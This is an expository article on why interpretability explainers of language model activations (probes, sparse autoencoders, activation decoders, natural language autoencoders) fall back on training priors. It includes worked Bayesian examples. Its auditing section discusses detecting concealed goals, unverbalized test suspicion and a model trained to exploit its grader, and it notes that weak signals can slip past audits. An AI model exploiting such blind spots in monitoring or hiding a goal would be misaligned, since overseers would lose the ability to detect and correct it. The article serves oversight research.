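# Prior-driven errors in models that explain neural activations

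## How learned explainers read activations and where their priors come from

A learned explainer is a model trained to turn a neural network's internal numbers (its activations) into something a person can use, such as a score, a list of named features, an answer or a paragraph of description. People build explainers because they can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, and because the text a language model writes can leave out much of what went into producing it. But training also gives an explainer defaults, so when the activations carry little information, it tends to return whatever was common in its training. A wrong output that arises this way is a prior-driven error.

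A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After every layer, the network holds one vector of numbers at each token position, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each activation has 4,096 entries. Because the model works from left to right, the activation at a given token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The network under study is called the target model. "Reading" its activations means fitting a function that maps them to an output people understand, using many examples for which the right output, or a stand-in for it, is available.

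### Five ways to read one token

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the start of a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The line break is the last token of the prompt, and the question is whether its activation already encodes "rabbit" before the model has written any of the second line. Of the five outputs described below, only the natural language autoencoder's was recorded. The others illustrate the form a result would take.

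A **linear probe** takes the activation $h$ and returns one number between 0 and 1, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into that range. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on labelled activations by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the correct label. A probe trained to detect whether the next line ends on an animal might return 0.9 at the line break, and its output applies only to that question.

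A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) converts the activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. Its loss is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty that keeps the list sparse. None of this involves words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that features are named afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they share. At the line break, the named features might be "rhyming verse", "rabbits" and "end of line", each with a strength.

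A **question-answering decoder** is a language model that takes an activation and a question in plain English. For example, it might answer "rabbit" when asked which word will end the next line. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the prompt names the layer, holds a placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The method rescales each activation to match the length of the decoder's own internal vector at the placeholder, then adds it to that vector. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned such decoders on about a million examples with known answers. The usual loss for this training is cross-entropy on the answer tokens.

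A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) consists of two language models: a verbalizer that turns the activation into a few short snippets of text $z$, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into a vector. After a supervised warm start, training minimises the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$ between the original and rebuilt activations. For the line break, the verbalizer of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote a paragraph that described a "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and predicted endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit". The paragraph also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt.

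The remaining option is to **ask the target model itself**. The input is text (the couplet plus a question about the intended rhyme), and the output is a sentence. The model was trained to predict text and then to behave as an assistant, and ordinarily no term in its loss rewards correct reports about its own activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a follow-up question lets the model draw new inferences from the whole context, and that the method relies on the model answering honestly.

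Asking and reading can give quite different results. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had the small open model Qwen3-8B report an author's age group, historical period or native language, under 32 phrasings of the question. For almost every phrasing it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a handful of its activations than when given the document. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the gap may be particular to weaker models.)

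### What comes back when the activation is empty

An explainer's prior is the distribution of outputs it would give if the activation told it nothing. For a probe one can work it out. Suppose that the activation has no bearing on the label and that a share $q$ of the training labels are positive. The expected loss of always returning $p$ is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. So a well-fitted probe falls back on the base rate, and it does so because its loss rewards exactly that. An SAE has a default of a different sort. Its inputs are typically centred, as *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted at Stanford, notes, so that the network models only how an activation differs from the average. With no features active, what it rebuilds is roughly the average activation.

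Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, observed the prior directly in explainers that write text. They gave a frozen language model a prompt asking for the meaning of a word, with an activation inserted in place of the word. They trained only a small adapter that transforms the activation before it is inserted, using cross-entropy on known descriptions. In its simplest form, the adapter is $f(h)=\alpha h+b$, so it outputs only $b$ when given a zero vector.

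| Model | Descriptions the adapter learned from | Output for a zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | SAE feature labels (Llama Scope) | "references to specific locations and their characteristics" |
| Llama-8B | SAE feature labels (Goodfire) | "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" |
| Llama-8B | Wikipedia topics | "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" |
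| Qwen-7B | Wikipedia topics | "the 1960s British rock band that pioneered psychedelic rock" |
| Qwen-14B | Wikipedia topics | "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire" |

All of these outputs are fluent, and the last three are highly specific. Nothing in their wording indicates that the input was empty. The adapter is never trained on zero vectors, so the table shows its default output but doesn't measure how much that default influences its readings of ordinary activations.

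A second experiment tests more directly how an explainer weighs its prior against the activation. Pepper and colleagues retrained an adapter on labels written in capital letters and then varied the factor by which they multiplied the activation. At a factor of 0.5, every output was in capitals, and a feature for event-handling code received the label "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE". At 1.3, the feature was correctly labeled "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5, the capitals had nearly vanished, and the output was an irrelevant remark about English prepositions. To score accuracy, they had a model write texts to fit each label and measured the share that activated the feature. It was 13% at the lowest factor, 43% at 2.1 and 25% at the highest.

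A prior can improve explanations as well as contaminate them. The vector $b$ alone accounts for about 85% of the improvement in loss over inserting the raw activation, mostly, it seems, because it steers the model toward the kind of phrase that counts as a description. However, the same vector also supplies content for the description, which is a problem.

### Where the prior comes from

Some of the prior comes from how often labels appear in the training data. The Goodfire adapter's outputs for the zero vector often begin "The assistant is", apparently because so many of its training labels describe an assistant doing something. Some of these labels are also duplicates. The event-handling feature above originally shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with dozens of other features. The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose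 (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and in one case found that they shared just 30% of their features.

Explainers built from language models can also draw on what they learned in pretraining. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use "privileged" only for information that can be obtained from a model's internals but not by prompting it. They worry that a decoder may recover the input text from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. In the couplet, a decoder needs to extract only "carrot" and "grab it" from the line break to produce "rabbit", since almost any language model would complete the rhyme that way. Its output would be the same whether or not the target model had settled on a rhyme. *Towards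 interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how often such descriptions reflect the explainer's own knowledge.

NLAs also get priors from their warm start. To initialize their verbalizer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list the features that a hypothetical language model would use to predict what comes next. They write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and "inevitably introduces unknown biases". The prompt required the last item to describe the very end of the snippet, and the paragraph about the couplet accordingly ends with an item on the "Final token". Later training does not reliably remove the content learned in the warm start either. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an NLA from deliberately false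 descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible.

The last source of priors is the question itself. A decoder asked "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" gets a topic and a likely answer before it uses any information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved the scores of their own question-answering decoders by about 10% in either direction. Activation Oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, so they often answer even when confidence is low. Some designs, including NLAs and the decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), remove the question's cue by using only a fixed instruction. However, the NLA prompt always requires four or five snippets, even when the activation holds little information.

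### Why auditors care

Anthropic uses NLAs in its pre-release audits of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors are looking for unusual content, such as a concealed goal or a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. A prior learned from ordinary text gives this kind of content the least weight, so if the activation holds only a faint trace of it, the NLA will probably give a bland description of an ordinary passage. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator could treat the absence of an alarming explanation as clearing the model.

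By the same reasoning, an unexpected explanation deserves more attention than an expected one. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA explanations for one such prompt mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before any plausible cue in the text. Across five transcripts, each with a different language switch, the explanations almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A general habit of mentioning foreign languages would not produce that pattern. The researchers later found faulty training data that accounted for the language switching.

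The explainer's own knowledge can even help an audit. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit flaws in the model that graded it, partly on documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. The NLA's training text contained none of these documents, yet its explanations sometimes named the study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% without it. But the researchers had started the NLA from a copy of the altered model, so its weights also held knowledge of the study. The NLA could therefore have named the study without reading the name from an activation, which hardly matters for finding the motive but is a serious problem for any claim that a particular activation contained the name.

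### False of the text, or false of the processing

An explanation can be wrong about the input or about the model's processing. The line about a white jacket is false of the input, as anyone can see by checking the prompt. The suggestion that the model is about to write "rabbit" is about the processing, so reading the prompt can't settle whether it is true. Anthropic also distinguishes invented details, which are easy to catch against the original text, from claims about internal reasoning, which are harder to verify.

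Nearly all published error rates are for claims that can be checked. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and look for support in the source text. One source sentence gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Across four publicly released NLAs, more than three quarters of claims lacked support or contradicted the source. Lek and colleagues state that their measure does not assess descriptions of the model's internal computation, so the figure does not show what share of those descriptions are false.

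An explanation can also lack support in the prompt and still be accurate about the target model. "The user is Russian" had no support in the English prompt, so someone checking it against the text would count it as an invention, yet it seems to have been a fair description of what the target model had inferred. Conversely, a decoder that only recovers the prompt can get every word right without conveying anything about what the target model did with it.

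A claim about a model's processing can be tested when it implies something about the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. A reader can tell from the text whether the mark is on the right answer, but not whether it caused the model's mistake. To establish that, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. They then scored the NLA's explanations against the result.

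For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the target model's activation at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the original explanation described a plan. Šekrst and Geld criticize a similar experiment in the same paper, arguing that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction in the prompt.

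## What errors a pull toward the prior would produce

Two simple models show how prior-driven errors differ from random ones. In one, an explainer estimates a number, and in the other, it chooses between two labels. Both are idealised, so we can use them to decide what to look for in real explainers, but they aren't evidence of how real explainers behave.

### Estimating a number

Suppose that some quantity $x$, such as how strongly a target model suspects a test, follows a normal distribution across inputs, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The explainer only has a reading $y = x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of $x$ over everything that remains possible once the reading is known. For normal distributions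 it is a weighted average of the reading and the prior mean:

$$\hat{x}=wy+(1-w)\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With no noise, $w=1$ and the estimate equals the reading. With a great deal of noise, $w$ is close to zero and the explainer returns roughly $\mu$ for every input. To find the bias, hold $x$ fixed and average over the noise. The reading then averages to $x$, so

$$E[\hat{x}\mid x]-x=wx+(1-w)\mu-x=(w-1)(x-\mu).$$

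Since $w$ is less than 1, high values come out too low and low values too high, by an amount that grows with their distance from the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The noise also contributes a variance of $w^2\sigma^2$, so the expected squared error for a given $x$ is

$$w^2\sigma^2+(1-w)^2(x-\mu)^2.$$

If $\tau=\sigma=1$, then $w=0.5$ and the error is $0.25+0.25(x-\mu)^2$, which is 0.25 at the mean and 1.25 two units away. The average error is 0.5, because $(x-\mu)^2$ averages 1. Reporting $y$ unchanged would give an error of 1 everywhere, so shrinkage halves the average error. It increases the error only for inputs more than about 1.73 units from the mean. These are about 8% of inputs, but an auditor looking for unusual content probably cares about them most.

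This pull can occur even if nothing went wrong in training. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) proves that an estimator of this kind is necessarily biased whenever there is statistical error, even if its prior is correct. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) points out that whether the estimator looks biased depends on what is held fixed. When the true value is fixed, the raw reading is right on average and the shrunken estimate is biased, but when the reading is fixed, the reverse holds. Among all inputs whose reading is two units above the mean, the true value averages one unit above the mean, which is the shrunken estimate.

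Averaging many estimates removes random error but leaves the bias. Take an input two units from the mean, and average many shrunken estimates of it, each from a fresh reading. The squared error falls from 1.25 to 1.00 and then stops falling. (Averaging the readings before shrinking would do better, since it reduces the noise and so raises $w$.)

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted the same weighted average to nine language models' estimates of length, position, distance and duration. When Llama-4 Maverick estimated the ratio between two line lengths, for example, its answers drifted toward the middle of the range. A fixed habit of answering near a particular number would produce the same drift, so Ma and colleagues also checked whether the weight on the prior increased when they blurred the images. In a Bayesian model it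 should increase, because $w$ falls as $\sigma^2$ rises, whereas a fixed habit would not change with the blur. With one exception, more accurate models tended to show stronger evidence of Bayesian behaviour.

The formula assumes that the noise is the same for all values of $x$. *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects*, a study of human vision, describes how internal noise can push estimates away from common values when a system encodes those values more precisely than rare ones. A target model might well encode familiar content more precisely than unfamiliar content, so an explainer that uses its prior correctly could still make some errors that point away from the typical answer.

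### Choosing between two labels

Suppose that 900 inputs are type A and 100 are type B, which could be the cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. The activation carries a signal that indicates the correct type 80% of the time for both types. The signal therefore indicates A for 740 inputs, of which 720 are A, and B for 260 inputs, of which only 80 are B. Even when the signal indicates B, the input is type A 69% of the time.

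An explainer can repeat this signal, report whichever type is more probable given the signal and the base rates, or sample from the posterior. Sampling from the posterior means answering "B" with the probability that the input is a B, given the same information. In the last row of the table, the explainer samples in the same way but uses an incorrect base rate of 1% for B.

| Explainer | Errors on A (of 900) | Errors on B (of 100) | Total errors | Share of wrong outputs that say "A" |
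|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the signal | 180 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Reports the likeliest type | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Samples, with correct base rates | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |
| Samples, believing B is 1% | 9 | 97 | 106 | 92% |

The explainer that reports the likeliest type makes the fewest errors. It answers "A" every time, which is right for 90% of inputs, but an explainer that never received an activation could do just as well, and the output is useless for finding a B. Ranking the four explainers by overall accuracy reverses their order by accuracy on B. The sampler with the wrong base rates makes fewer errors than the one with the right base rates (106 versus 150), so a good average score can't rule out an overweighted prior.

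The most likely answer is "B" only when the signal indicates B and is strong enough to outweigh the base rates. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of A. A signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the type it indicates by 80/20, or 4, so A remains more likely even when the signal indicates B. Above 90% accuracy, the factor exceeds 9 and the same explainer starts to follow the signal. At 95%, it would make 45 errors on A and 5 on B. A modest loss of information in the activations could therefore make an explainer go from reporting most unusual cases to reporting none.

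Real explainers choose their answers in different ways. A probe with a cutoff of 0.5 reports the likelier of two labels, while language-model decoders can do something closer to sampling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run their verbalizer at temperature 1, so it draws each token according to its predicted probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one, as it would at temperature 0. But reconstruction training doesn't guarantee that these probabilities match a correct posterior.

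Drawing several explanations from one activation and keeping the most common answer may not help either. In the example, "A" is the likelier answer under either signal, so the majority over enough samples is always "A". Voting would turn the correct sampler into the explainer that misses every B. The samples all come from the same reading, so they add no new information about the input.

Sampling also reduces accuracy. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that drawing an answer from the posterior gives twice the lowest possible squared error. In the numeric example, the error is 1.0 instead of 0.5, which is no better on average than repeating the raw reading. But the outputs vary as much as the true values do, and rare answers appear at the correct rate.

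### Why correct sampling produces symmetric errors

The two 75s in the table are no coincidence. For any number of types, let $T_{ij}$ be the share of inputs that are of type $i$ but receive the label $j$. The explainer's output depends only on the reading $y$ and on its own random draw. Once $y$ is fixed, the output therefore carries no further information about the truth, and the two probabilities multiply:

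$$T_{ij}=E_y\big[P(i\mid y)\,Q(j\mid y)\big],$$

where $P(i\mid y)$ is the true posterior and $Q(j\mid y)$ is the probability that the explainer answers $j$. A correct sampler has $Q=P$, so the expression inside the brackets becomes $P(i\mid y)P(j\mid y)$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves that product unchanged, and hence $T_{ij}=T_{ji}$. As many B's receive the label "A" as A's receive the label "B", however noisy the signal is.

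*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) proves this result for algorithms that sharpen blurred photographs. The result follows from what statistical physicists call the Nishimori identity. *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) gives a short proof of the identity. Drawing a truth and then a reading is equivalent to drawing a reading and then a truth from the posterior, so a posterior sample can replace the truth. According to *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), the equivalence applies in the "Bayes optimal" case, where the sampler uses the correct prior and the correct description of the noise.

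An excess of errors in one direction therefore rules out correct sampling for the inputs tested. If far more B's come out as "A" than the reverse, as with the 97 and 9 in the table, the natural explanations are that the explainer gives A more than its real share or that it leans toward the likeliest answer. But the same excess can also appear when the test set has a different mix from the training data. If a correct sampler for 900 A's and 100 B's faced 500 of each, it would make about 42 errors on A and 374 on B, because its prior would fit the training data but be too strong for the test. A distorted signal can also produce the excess. A target model might store unusual cases so poorly that its activations resemble those of ordinary ones, and an explainer that only repeated the signal would then show the excess without having any prior. Telling these causes apart takes controlled comparisons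 on real explainers. Equal error counts don't show that an explainer uses its input either, since one that ignored the signal and guessed at the base rates would make 90 errors on each type with the original 900 and 100 inputs.

Jalal and colleagues tested the prediction on cats and dogs. They trained an image generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, reduced 500 photographs of dogs and 125 of cats to 8 by 8 pixels, and had two algorithms rebuild them. PULSE, an existing algorithm, turned 101 of the cats into dogs and only 10 of the dogs into cats. The other algorithm, approximate posterior sampling, made 70 errors on cats and 59 on dogs. They then reversed the proportions in both the training and the test images, and PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog. This is good evidence that PULSE's errors follow the training frequencies, because if cats were simply harder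 to rebuild than dogs, they would have been harder in both experiments. When the images in the mostly-dog experiment were reduced to a single pixel, posterior sampling made 102 errors on cats and 106 on dogs. Guessing "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 20% of the time would give close to the same result, about 100 errors on each.

### Three claims about typical answers

Someone who says that an explainer "errs toward the typical" could mean any of the following:

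- Wrong outputs tend to be typical answers.
- Unusual inputs receive wrong outputs more often.
- Most wrong outputs, by count, occur on typical inputs.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The explainer that repeats the signal has a 20% error rate on both types, but 90% of its errors occur on A because there are nine times as many A's. In all of those errors it answers "B", the unusual answer. Similarly, older mothers are more likely to have a child with Down syndrome, but where most births are to younger women, most children with Down syndrome have younger mothers. A large number of errors on ordinary inputs is therefore not an argument against a pull toward the prior.

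A higher error rate on unusual inputs also doesn't show that the prior is too strong. The correct sampler gets 8% of A's and 75% of B's wrong, although only half of its wrong outputs are "A". When two groups have equal numbers of errors, the smaller group has the higher error rate, which Jalal and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method.

With two labels, an error on an A is always an answer of "B", so if most errors occur on typical inputs, most wrong outputs are atypical. With three or more labels, most errors can occur on typical inputs and most wrong outputs can still be typical. Suppose that the 900 common inputs are split equally between two types, and that an explainer mistakes each type for the other 30% of the time and gives every B one of the two common labels. It makes 270 errors on common inputs and 100 on B's. Every wrong output is then a typical answer, and the error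 rate is 100% on B's against 30% on the rest, but 73% of the errors still occur on typical inputs. Similarly, in the numeric example, inputs more than two units from the mean are about 5% of the total and contribute about 15% of the squared error, so the more ordinary inputs contribute about 85%.

Language models provide evidence for some of these claims separately. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had GPT-4 decode sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the correct answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable. This supports the claim about error rates but doesn't show what the model wrote when it was wrong. The paper also used sentences with one odd word, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" If the prior drives the errors, the model should write a similar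 but more probable sentence, presumably with "own" in place of "owl".

*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) examined the errors of models that read text in photographs. On rare combinations of letters, the models mostly replaced what was written with a similar string from their training data, and less often made scattered errors in single characters. The part of the model that writes out the text was also most confident where it was most often wrong. Visual uncertainty alone should have lowered its confidence there, so the two findings together make a decent case for a prior.

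Recurring errors are weaker evidence of a pull toward the prior. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) examined a model that reads the elements of a computer screen. When the model misread the same text twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% for simulated independent errors. On new screens, 93.2% of its errors fell on elements it had misread before, although those elements made up only 36% of what it read. These results rule out independent random error for that model. A second model's errors also recurred more often than chance, but by less than the margin set in advance. However, a tiny font could cause the same misreading every time without any influence from a prior. Attributing the errors to the prior would require showing that the model tended to expect the wrong text it wrote.

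### Ordinary inputs with one unusual detail

Many real inputs are ordinary in every respect except one, and a prior can then supply the wrong detail while everything else in the output is right. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with altered pictures, including dogs with a fifth leg and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every counting question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%. Another 75.7% of their answers were the specific wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from common knowledge, and only about 7% were other mistakes. The perfect scores on the unaltered pictures don't show that the models counted, since a model answering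 from memory would have earned them too.

The odds calculation shows how a strong prior can outweigh good evidence. Suppose an explainer starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs, and the picture favours five legs by a factor of 50. The odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of four. Anything that makes the animal easier to recognise as a dog also strengthens the expectation of four legs, so clearer context can make the answer worse. The results of Vo and colleagues fit this account. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and adding the subject's name to the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Masking may also have made the objects easier to count, so the effect of the name is better evidence, although it is small. *CounterCount* (2026) sets up the same kind of conflict and traces such expectations to the language models these systems are built on.

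A text explanation can go wrong in the same way. In the sentence about Jonn Hart, the idea that a performer has a different real name is ordinary, but the name Di'Jonn Grizzell is rare. The explanation that Lek and colleagues quote kept the idea but got the name wrong. Two of the invented surnames, Gellell and Ellzell, are uncommon but resemble Grizzell. One plausible reading is that part of the surname's spelling came from the activation and the rest from the prior. A single example can't establish that, but it suggests that one should judge typicality claim by claim, in light of the rest of the input, because sorting whole texts into ordinary and unusual would class this one as ordinary. Researchers can also deliberately break the link between a detail and its context in test data, as Li and colleagues did by shuffling the attributes of invented people so that a name no longer helped predict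 a person's country or favourite food.

### A best guess or the evidence behind it

The signal may be more useful to an auditor than the explainer's best guess. In the example with 900 A's and 100 B's, the explainer that reports the likeliest type answers "A" for every input, including the 260 whose signal is "B". Those 260 contain 80 of the 100 B's, so an auditor who saw the signal could examine them first.

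Courts face the same choice when they hear forensic experts. In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) recommends that an expert report only a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The judge or jury then multiplies it by their own prior odds:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{likelihood ratio}\times\text{prior odds}.$$

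A signal of "B" has a likelihood ratio of 4. With base-rate odds of 1 to 9, it yields posterior odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of a B. An auditor with independent grounds to consider B as likely as A would get 4 to 1, or 80%. If the explainer reported only the 31% and the auditor applied a base rate to it as if it were raw evidence, the base rate would count twice. Someone who knows the explainer's prior can divide it out, just as anyone who knows $w$ and $\mu$ in the numeric example can recover the reading from the estimate. But if the output is "A" every time, nobody can recover the signal from it.

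Evidence without a base rate can also mislead. Cuellar describes a murder case in which a zipper pull tab from the defendant's yard matched the victim's jacket. On her assumptions, the likelihood ratio was about 101, but so many other tabs existed that the odds of this one having come from the jacket were only about 1 in 5 million. An audit for something rare has the same problem. If one activation in 10,000 contained a sign of a concealed goal, a signal that was right 80% of the time would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every 10,000 activations and find, on average, less than one real case.

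Auditors also introduce a selection effect, because they tend to look hardest at the most alarming outputs. Van Zwet and Cator prove that if one keeps only readings above some threshold, the raw readings exaggerate the size of the true effect, but the bias of the shrunken estimate vanishes as the threshold rises, provided that the prior is correct. So it seems reasonable to use the evidence to choose which outputs to investigate, then base conclusions about them on the posterior.

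Another objection, made in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), is that likelihood ratios depend on personal judgments, and that Bayesian theory doesn't support one person adopting another's ratio. Cuellar's figure, for example, rests on a guess that non-matching tabs were 100 times as common as matching ones. For an explainer, the ratio would depend on how often an activation looks the same without a concealed goal, and nobody has such counts for most of the statements an NLA can write.

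A rough substitute is to compare the odds a decoder assigns to an answer when given the real activation with the odds it assigns when given an uninformative one. In the two-label example, those odds are 4 to 9 and 1 to 9, and dividing the first by the second recovers the likelihood ratio of 4. With a real decoder, the result is only as reliable as the second set of odds. Those may be unreliable if the decoder never saw an uninformative input in training, as was the case for the adapters that received a zero vector.

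## Probes and sparse autoencoders

Neither a linear probe nor a sparse autoencoder contains a language model that could fill gaps with plausible details, so any bias toward typical cases must have another source. In a linear probe, the offset $b$ encodes the prior, so we can calculate its effect exactly. A sparse autoencoder doesn't estimate base rates, but it has a limited number of features, and training favors the ones that most reduce the average error.

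### How a probe falls back on the base rate

Return to the 900 A's and 100 B's, and suppose that the signal is a single entry $x$ of the activation, equal to 1 when it indicates B and 0 when it indicates A. A logistic probe outputs $\sigma(wx+b)$ as the probability of B. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to $b$ is zero, which works out to

$$\sum_i \sigma(wx_i+b)=\sum_i y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a B and 0 for an A. The scores on the training set therefore add up to 100, the number of B's, however weak the signal is. Most probes also have a penalty on large weights (regularisation), which keeps them from fitting noise. The penalty usually leaves $b$ alone, so the total stays at 100, and the penalty only affects how far the scores spread around their average of 10%.

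| Fit | Score when the signal indicates A | Score when it indicates B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3% | 31% |
| Penalty that halves $w$ | 6% | 21% |
| Penalty so heavy that $w$ is almost 0 | 10% | 10% |
| No penalty, each B counted nine times | 20% | 80% |

Without a penalty, the probe returns the correct posterior probabilities. Adding $9.3w^2$ to the summed loss halves the weight, from 2.77 to 1.39, and moves both scores closer to 10% than the evidence justifies. With only 90 A's and 10 B's, the same penalty gives scores of 9% and 12%, because the loss is summed over fewer examples while the penalty stays the same. So a probe for something rare, fitted on a small dataset, may return little more than the base rate.

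Unless the B's get extra weight, a cutoff of 0.5 hides the signal, but the order of the scores survives as long as $w$ is above zero. The usual measure of that order is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen B scores higher than a randomly chosen A, with ties counting half. It is 0.80 with no penalty and still 0.80 with the halved weight. An auditor can therefore get the signal back by lowering the cutoff, or by counting each B nine times in training, which moves the default to 50%. (A real activation has thousands of entries, and the penalty also changes how the probe combines them, so the order can suffer as well.)

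Dingeto (2026) reports an extreme case in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, jointly with linear probes, called heads, so that the model would keep certain content easy to read. For each word on a list, a head predicted whether the word had occurred in the preceding stretch of text. With 8 or 64 words on the list, a fresh probe fitted afterwards reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without heads. With 512 words, the head's loss fell as expected, but the training made nothing readable to a fresh probe.

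The head scored well by always predicting "absent" because so many of the 512 words were rare. For a word that occurs in 1% of passages, always answering 1% gives an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for always answering 50%. Dingeto then gave the rare positive cases up to 100 times the weight, and fresh probes reached 0.97 to 0.99 across all 512 words. The head and the model trained together, so the shortcut affected what the model stored as well as what the head predicted. An ordinary probe on a frozen model can also default to "absent", but it can't erase information from the model.

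### Checking what the probe itself contributes

A probe can also do well because it has memorised its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammatical information in the activations doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

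Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective, perhaps because the word itself is easier to recover from the first.

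*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solver memorises the training words and guesses the most frequent tag for any new word. Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags in proportion to how common the real ones are, which makes this guess correct more often than a uniformly random guess would be. A control score therefore reflects both memorisation and base-rate guessing.

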